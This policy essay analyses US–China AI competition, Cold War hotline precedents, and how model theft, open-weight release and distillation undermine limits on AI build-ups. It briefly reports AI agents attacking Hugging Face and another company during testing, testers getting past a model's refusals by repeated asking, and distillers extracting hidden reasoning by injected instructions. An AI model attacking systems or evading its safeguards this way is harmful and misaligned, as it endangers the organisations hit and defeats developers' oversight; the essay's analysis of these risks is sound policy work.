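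Such a coalition could agree on test methods and a format for incident reports. It would have much less power over a build-up, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese. Britain could at least set an example with Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London. But Britain has chosen to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This makes it harder for Burnham to ask other governments to act first.

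Politico compares the plan with Gordon Brown's G20 summit in 2009, after the financial crisis. That precedent is fairly encouraging for the form of the compact. The G20 can't make binding law, but its members created a board to coordinate financial standards, and many later wrote stricter bank rules into their own law. However, they were responding to an enormous loss that every government could see, and Burnham is asking governments to act before one occurs.

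### What hotlines and incident agreements achieved

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The next year the superpowers set up a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow.

The link was useful in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* by mistake, President Johnson sent aircraft towards the ship and used the link to tell Moscow that they were only investigating. Without that message, Soviet officers might have thought that America was joining the war. But leaders can send threats over a hotline as quickly as reassurance. Two days later, the Soviet premier used the link to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance, and Johnson moved a fleet closer to Syria.

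The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with American and Soviet warships and aircraft that harassed each other. Captains had to avoid collisions, signal their intentions and stop simulating attacks. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common, although both fleets kept modernising. The rules did not stop deliberate acts, such as when two Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988.

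These agreements made some crises safer without limiting any build-up. The Soviet nuclear stockpile grew from roughly 4,000 warheads in 1963, when the hotline opened, to about 40,000 in 1986.

China's record with such channels is less reassuring. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane in 2001, American officials spent hours trying to reach anyone in authority in Beijing. In 2022 China suspended several military contacts to protest against a visit to Taiwan by the Speaker of the US House of Representatives. In 2023 its defence minister refused a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Some Chinese strategists argue that safety rules encourage American patrols near China by making them less risky. China may resist an AI channel less, because either country's models could cause the accident.

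A warning also has to reach the right people. Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket it launched in January 1995, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and officers brought President Yeltsin the briefcase he would have used to order a nuclear strike.

### How notice would work for AI

If a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face in July got into a Chinese power company, Beijing would have to decide whether the United States had ordered the attack. A prompt warning might help, though an attacker could also send one.

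Let *p* be the chance, before any message, that the attack was deliberate. Let *a* be the chance that an attacker would send a false warning, and *h* the chance that a government would report a real accident. After a warning, the chance that the attack was deliberate is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*h*).

If *p* is 30 percent, *a* is 30 percent and *h* is 90 percent, a warning lowers the chance to 12.5 percent and silence raises it to 75 percent. A channel therefore makes silence more suspicious, which is dangerous if a government doesn't report an accident because it doesn't know about it.

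This could easily happen with AI, because a company may discover the incident before its government does, or miss it altogether. If Washington learned of only half the accidents in time, *h* would fall to 45 percent, and the chance that silence indicated a deliberate attack would be only 35 percent. A Chinese official who still assumed that *h* was 90 percent would greatly overestimate the danger. The incident channel therefore depends on rules that make companies report to their governments quickly, which the Manchester Compact would call for.

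A useful warning would give the victim details such as how to recognise the rogue agents and shut them down. These details would also make the warning more believable, because an attacker would be reluctant to provide them. But they might reveal how the model works or which flaws it exploited, which a company would be reluctant to tell a foreign government.

### Whether human control makes war less likely

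There is good evidence that a human can prevent a disaster. In September 1983 a new Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that a real attack would involve so few and reported a false alarm. But people also misread correct information. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people.

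A pledge of "human involvement" guarantees neither the few minutes nor the reason for doubt that Petrov had. If an AI proposes 600 targets a day to five officers who each work ten hours, each officer has five minutes per target. If it proposes 6,000, each has 30 seconds and can do little more than agree, though a human is still involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He also said that China's armed forces want AI so they can decide faster than their adversaries.

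Checking compliance is harder than it was at sea, where a captain could see and photograph another ship breaking the rules. An outsider who sees a missile launch can't tell whether a person or a program chose the target. States could keep secure records of who approved each decision and how long it took, but few armed forces would show them to a rival.

### Whether these promises can replace limits

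People who oppose limits on building can argue that notice and human control are enough. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided a direct war for decades while their arsenals grew, so governments may be able to manage dangerous technology without capping it. These promises also don't require the leader to give up its lead. Bessent said the agreement on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition". Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, similarly says in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that the United States wants to manage the risks together with China while keeping its own technological advantage.

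The Cold War supports this argument only in part. Hotlines helped leaders avoid misunderstandings, but the superpowers also had missile submarines that could survive a first strike, so neither side expected the other's next hundred warheads to leave it defenceless. If Fearon is right that AI won't overturn nuclear deterrence, the same combination might work again, and better communication would deal with much of the remaining danger.

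If a rival expects AI to shift power quickly, these promises do little to solve Powell's commitment problem. Leaders could talk on the hotline every day, keep humans in charge of every weapon and still decide to attack. An incident channel might even add to their alarm if the reports showed how fast the other side's AI was improving.

Notice and human control are therefore at best a partial substitute for limits, but they can prepare the way for them. The hotline opened nine years before the superpowers first agreed to limit their long-range missiles, and officials used those years to learn how to negotiate about nuclear weapons. Governments may have less time with AI. For now, the two governments could test their channel by sending practice alerts at unannounced times and measuring how long each alert takes to reach someone with the authority to act.

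## What changes when capabilities can be copied

The hotline and the missile treaties dealt with weapons that stayed where a country put them. AI chips also stay where they are put, but a rival can copy a trained model, or the method for making one, without taking it from the builder. Copying therefore changes how dangerous a build-up is and which promises can limit it.

### Silos, data centres, models and know-how

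| | Missile silo | Data centre | Model weights | Research know-how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders count it? | Yes, with satellites | Yes, if it is large | No. A file can have any number of hidden copies. | No |
| Can its owner move it? | No | Only the chips, over days or weeks | Yes, within hours | Yes, when people move |
| Can a rival copy it? | Only by building another | Only by buying more chips | Yes, at almost no cost | Yes, but learning takes time |
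| Can an attacker destroy it? | Only with a powerful, accurate weapon | Yes, even with a few drones | Only by finding every copy | Hardly |
| Can its owner give it up for good? | Yes, in plain view | Yes, if inspectors watch it scrap the chips | It can delete the file but can't prove that no copy remains | No, though skills fade |

Under the 1991 START treaty, a country eliminated a missile silo by blowing it up or digging it out, then left the hole open so the other side's satellites could photograph it. Inspectors could similarly watch a country destroy its AI chips. But if they watched it wipe a model's weights from every disk in a building, they still couldn't tell whether it had kept a copy elsewhere.

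Know-how can disappear if nobody uses it. The United States once made a material for nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank, and then stopped. By the time it needed more in the 2000s, most of the experts had left and few records had been kept, so it spent years relearning the process. A long halt to AI research might have a similar effect, but a pause of a few months would not.

### What a thief can take

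Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and each takes up one byte. The file is then 2 terabytes. At 100 megabytes a second, sending it takes

2,000,000 megabytes / 100 = 20,000 seconds,

or about 5.6 hours. The figures are invented but realistic. The weights of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. If a company limited outgoing traffic to 1 megabyte a second, sending the 2-terabyte file would take 23 days, which would give the company much longer to notice. But an employee could still carry the file out on a pocket-sized drive.

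The thief also needs chips to run the model. Suppose that 16 chips can run 200 AI agents. At that rate, 100,000 agents need 8,000 chips, which would draw 12 megawatts if each chip and its cooling use 1.5 kilowatts. A thief with 160 chips could run only 2,000 agents, while an owner with 8,000 chips could run 50 times as many of the same quality. Tom's Hardware reports that one actual model, Kimi K3, needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips to run, and more to serve many users.

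The advantage from owning more chips shrinks as software improves. If the number of chips needed per agent fell by two-thirds each year, the 100,000 agents would need about 890 chips after two years. Some dangerous tasks also require very little computing. In a test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, built working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. A shortage of chips would therefore limit a huge automated research programme more than it would limit a single break-in.

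### Theft

RAND has defined five security levels for model weights. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that level 1 is meant to keep out amateurs, level 3 cybercrime syndicates and disloyal insiders, and level 5 a state that has made the developer a priority target. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The Financial Times relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify its report. But the FAR.AI talk gave a similar estimate, putting most frontier laboratories between levels 2 and 3.

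If these estimates are right, a determined intelligence service could probably steal a frontier model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That is only mildly reassuring, because a victim still has its own copy of the weights and may not notice the theft, or may notice and prefer not to tell anyone.

A stolen model may be more dangerous than the original. Many safeguards are in the weights, so a thief could remove them and pass on an unrestricted version, as *AI Security Priorities* warns. A thief also doesn't face the lawsuits and loss of customers that encourage companies to be careful.

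### Open release

A developer can also give the weights away. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer then permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them, improve the safeguards on every copy or withdraw the model. DeepSeek V4-Pro, one of the models AISI tested, occasionally refused to help with a cyberattack task, but the testers got round this by asking a few more times.

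Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones vary from about two months to ten. In an analysis published in May, Epoch AI found that the lag had averaged four months since January 2026. For cyberattack skills, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI put the lag on its cyber index at six to seven months. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, found that most open-weight models were two to six months behind when they came out, according to Headtopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese news summary from December.

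The choice of test explains part of this spread. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of eight to ten months when the questions were private and four to six months when they were public. Developers can prepare their models for public questions, so the longer lag is probably more accurate. These figures leave out unreleased models.

The gap may be growing. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published by Tom's Hardware, estimated in November that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, could fall up to nine months behind because of tighter rules on renting chips and better defences against distillation.

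### Distillation

Distillation trains a new model on an existing model's answers to a great many questions, so it doesn't require a break-in. The most valuable answers include the reasoning the original model writes out first, because the new model can then learn how to reach a result. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but American companies accuse Chinese ones of distilling theirs without permission.

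In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. By September, Anthropic had accused at least seven Chinese laboratories. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). Alibaba's operators allegedly made Claude reveal its reasoning by adding an instruction to every request. Moonshot allegedly forwarded its own customers' questions to Claude and passed off the replies as Kimi's.

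Three American security agencies supported the accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and calls distillation the "critical core" of their AI development. It adds that the Chinese government probably knew. The agencies may have evidence they can't publish, but some of the details are careless. The document says DeepSeek copied from Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, although Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025.

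Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. Large-scale distillation probably took place, since Anthropic's account is detailed and the agencies support it. How much it helped is much less clear, because the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the new models learned.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new defences had cut distillers' data collection by around 90 to 99 percent. If the same percentages applied to exchanges, Alibaba's 151 million would fall to between 1.5 million and 15 million. The higher figure would still be close to the 16 million that had alarmed Anthropic in February.

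CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that Anthropic expects a permanent contest with those trying to copy its models, and has not yet seen a very sophisticated, persistent attempt to get round the new defences. When safeguards on Claude Fable 5 spoiled Z.ai's attempts to copy its cyber skills, Z.ai allegedly switched to an older Claude model and another company's model. One company's defences may therefore achieve little while a competitor offers a similar model with weaker protection.

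### The spread of ideas

Research methods spread through papers, conversations and job changes, and sometimes knowing that something works is enough for others to reproduce it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering, but kept its full reasoning and training method secret. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, 130 days later and published much of its own method, which other developers could use. The American agencies say that distillation also helped DeepSeek build R1, so it is hard to tell how much of R1 came from ideas alone.

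Chips still matter when ideas improve because, as Anthropic points out, finding better ideas takes many experiments. An idea that doubles what each chip can do also adds more in total for a country with a million chips than for one with 100,000. But the country with fewer chips might still gain enough to pass a dangerous threshold.

### How copying affects the motive to attack

In his argument about preventive war, Powell assumed that a shift in power would last. If a rival can regain rough parity by copying, it has to accept a bad bargain only temporarily, while the damage from a war would be permanent.

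Suppose a state looks *N* years ahead and expects its rival's lead to last for *T* of them. As before, war destroys a share *d* of what is in dispute, and the lead raises the rival's chance of victory by Δ. If the state cares equally about every year, war is worthwhile only when

*T*/*N* > *d* / (Δ(1 − *d*)).

If war destroys a fifth of the value and the lead adds 40 percentage points to the rival's chance of victory, the right-hand side is 0.625. Over a 20-year period, the lead would have to last more than 12.5 years to justify war. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14 months. On these assumptions, such a lead is far too short to justify war.

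Sabotage can be far less damaging than war. If *d* were only 2 percent, a lead of about one year would be enough to make it worthwhile. This rough estimate suggests that the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants could make sabotage tempting even if it did not make war worthwhile.

Copying does little to calm a rival that thinks the leader could use a few months' advantage to dominate it permanently. Copying can also give the leader a motive to attack. A leader that expects others to copy its model expects its relative strength to decline, so it may want to use its advantage before it disappears. This is another reason to take seriously Burdette and Demelash's view that a state is more likely to fight to keep a monopoly than to prevent one.

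Copied models can also reach countries and groups that could never have built them. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that the spread of AI could make smaller wars more likely to draw in great powers, though they don't predict when. A short American lead over China could therefore reduce one danger while adding this one.

### How much room a leader has to slow down

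Amodei wants the US to slow down only as far as its lead over China allows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. Copying makes the question harder to answer because the follower's speed depends partly on the leader's.

Let *v* be the number of points a month by which the leader improves on some capability index, and *u* the number by which the follower would improve without copying. Suppose that copying also closes a share *k* of the remaining gap each month. The gap then settles at

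(*v* − *u*) / *k*.

Epoch AI found that the four-month gap between open-weight and closed models amounted to 8 points on its index, or about 2 points a month. Suppose the leader gains 2 points a month (*v*), the follower gains 1 point a month without copying (*u*), and copying closes one-eighth of the gap each month (*k*). The gap then settles at 8 points. If the leader slows to 1.5 points a month, the gap shrinks to 4 points, and the follower also slows to 1.5 points a month because it has less to copy. The leader stays ahead unless its speed falls below 1 point a month.

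The leader in this example can therefore slow down by up to half and stay in front. If the follower could manage 1.8 points a month without copying, the leader could slow down by only a tenth. People who say that Chinese progress depends heavily on distillation should conclude that America has more room to slow down than a four-month lead suggests. Anyone who believes the Chinese denials has more reason to worry about slowing down.

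Halving *k* with better defences would double the gap to 16 points, or eight months at the leader's original speed. Such defences would also limit how much one developer's progress raises everyone's level. A careful company may build a powerful model with good safeguards, but within months a less careful company can have similar abilities without them. Anthropic says, for example, that users can easily get round the safeguards on GLM-5.3. A reviewer judging a build-up should therefore also consider what the builder's competitors are likely to gain from it.

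### Sabotage and deletion

An attack on a data centre destroys chips but may leave every important model intact. If saboteurs have a 90 percent chance of destroying any given copy of a model, independently of the others, they have a 73 percent chance of destroying all the copies if there are three, and a 35 percent chance if there are ten. Storing an extra copy is cheap, so almost any developer could keep ten.

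Sabotage can still delay a project, because the developer has to replace or rent chips before it can use the model at scale. For supporters of MAIM, this means an attack works best before the feared model exists. Afterwards, hackers with enough access to damage the weights may also be able to copy them. Their government might find a copy more useful than a delay, and two countries would then have the dangerous model.

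A government can't prove that it has deleted a model that failed a safety test, as promised, because it could have kept a copy. For the same reason, it can't hand over model weights as a deposit against bad behaviour, as it could with chips. Inspectors can check what declared chips are running, so a ban on running a certain model is more practical than a ban on possessing it.

A government that has secretly kept a banned model could start using it as soon as it got enough chips, while a government without the model would first have to train one, which could take months. A limit on training therefore gives other states more warning than a promise to delete the trained model.

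### Security against transparency

Strong security makes a model harder to steal, but it also makes it harder for a rival to see what the model can do. The rival may be relieved that terrorists can't get the weights and still be alarmed that it can't tell how capable the model is.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests a way to ease this conflict. A developer would keep a model's weights at a few sites whose security another party could verify. Inspectors could then monitor everything the model did, provided no copy escaped. But security against the most capable states could take many years to develop.

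Keeping a model at a few sites would also make the programme easier to disable in a surprise attack. A developer could reduce this risk by storing encrypted backups elsewhere and keeping the keys at the monitored sites, under the control of both countries. It would have to weigh the risk of losing every key in an attack against the risk of someone stealing one.

Outside evaluators can see inside a laboratory, but they add to the number of people who might leak the weights. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking them in a given year. With 1,000 such people, the chance of a leak is 9.5 percent a year. With 50 it is 0.5 percent, and adding six evaluators raises it to about 0.56 percent. A company worried about theft would therefore reduce the risk much more by restricting access among its own staff than by keeping evaluators out. Evaluators can also do much of their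 work without being able to download the weights.

Defences against distillation create a similar conflict. The American agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. A foreign government testing a model over the internet could unknowingly get worse answers and so underestimate the model. Hiding a model's reasoning, another defence, also deprives independent researchers of evidence about how the model behaves.

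### What happened to controls on hacking tools

Hacking software is the closest precedent, since it too can be stolen, published and reused. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group that coordinates arms export controls, added tools for "intrusion software" to its control list. Intrusion software gets past a computer's defences to take data or change how programs run. The members controlled the systems used to create, deliver and command it, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself, which security researchers handle every day.

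Researchers objected strongly to the strict rules that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2015, fearing they would need an export licence to tell a foreign company about a flaw in its software. The department shelved the draft in response. In 2017 Wassenaar members added exemptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks, and the American rules took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original Wassenaar decision.

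Licences gave governments some power over companies that sold hacking tools. In 2016 Italy revoked a broad export licence held by Hacking Team, an Italian company. But licences could not control copies that had already leaked. In July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of the company's files, and within days criminals were using one of its attacks. Wassenaar's controls also exempt software freely available to the public, and open-weight models present the same gap.

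American export policy on AI had this gap too. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced controls on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but exempted open-weight models. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, just before companies would have had to comply. By Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would have fallen below the threshold.

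Even an intelligence agency can lose control of its tools. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, an attack that the US National Security Agency had developed against Windows. The next month North Korean hackers used it in WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals, and in June Russian military hackers used it in NotPetya. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

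After a software fix makes a particular attack useless, a stolen AI model can still be used to look for new flaws, which makes it harder to control than EternalBlue. But frontier models are easier to control in that they need expensive chips that few companies can make, while EternalBlue could run on an ordinary computer.

States have also tried to limit what they do with hacking tools. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions into American companies afterwards, although the decline had begun before the agreement. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. It may have helped for a time, but it did not provide for inspections and depended on the wider relationship between the two countries.

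### Which limits still work

Limits on chips hold up best when models can be copied, because a state that steals a model still needs hardware to run many copies of it or to train a successor. Anthropic notes that distillation also requires a minimum amount of compute. There is some evidence that such limits have an effect. Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai has postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips.

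Chips can be smuggled, though. American prosecutors have accused three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. If each chip and its share of the server cost $50,000, the servers would contain 50,000 chips, enough to run 625,000 agents at the ratio used earlier. Limits on chips therefore need a register and inspections. Such limits will do little to stop a small group from using a copied model for a single attack.

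Restraint on release mainly gives defenders time. Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson) quotes Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, who predicted that China would have an equivalent by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. If he is right, defenders will have had roughly 8 to 12 months to fix the flaws such a model can find. The delay is useful, but it ends for everyone as soon as any developer publishes a comparable model.

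The United States has done little to delay open releases. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports that the US government told companies its planned voluntary safety tests would not cover open-weight models. The Chinese blog FuneralAI says in *Open Models are the United Front of AI* that the release of Kimi K3 led the government to consider restricting American companies' use of open models. More than 270 companies and organisations, including Nvidia and Microsoft, signed a letter supporting open models, and the government did not ban K3.

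Open models also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company used a model from Z.ai to investigate because it couldn't rely on an American one. A sensible compromise would be to test open-weight models before release and delay the most dangerous ones until defenders had used a similar model for a fixed period. China would have to take part, since its companies publish many of the strongest open models.

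Better security helps every other limit work, including a pause, which achieves little if a less careful rival steals the best model. It also doesn't depend on agreement with anyone else and, unlike a pause, doesn't require a developer to give up its lead. Its main drawback is that it hides progress, so a government that wants to reassure a rival would have to combine it with inspections or regular reports.

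Promises about how AI is used don't depend on who has the model. If two governments agree to keep AI away from nuclear launch decisions, the promise means the same whether one or both have a frontier model. But copying makes it harder to identify who has broken a promise. If someone uses a downloaded Chinese model to attack an American power company, investigators may be able to identify the model, but that would be almost no help in identifying the attacker. An incident channel would be useful here because Washington could ask Beijing to help trace the attacker before deciding whether to retaliate.
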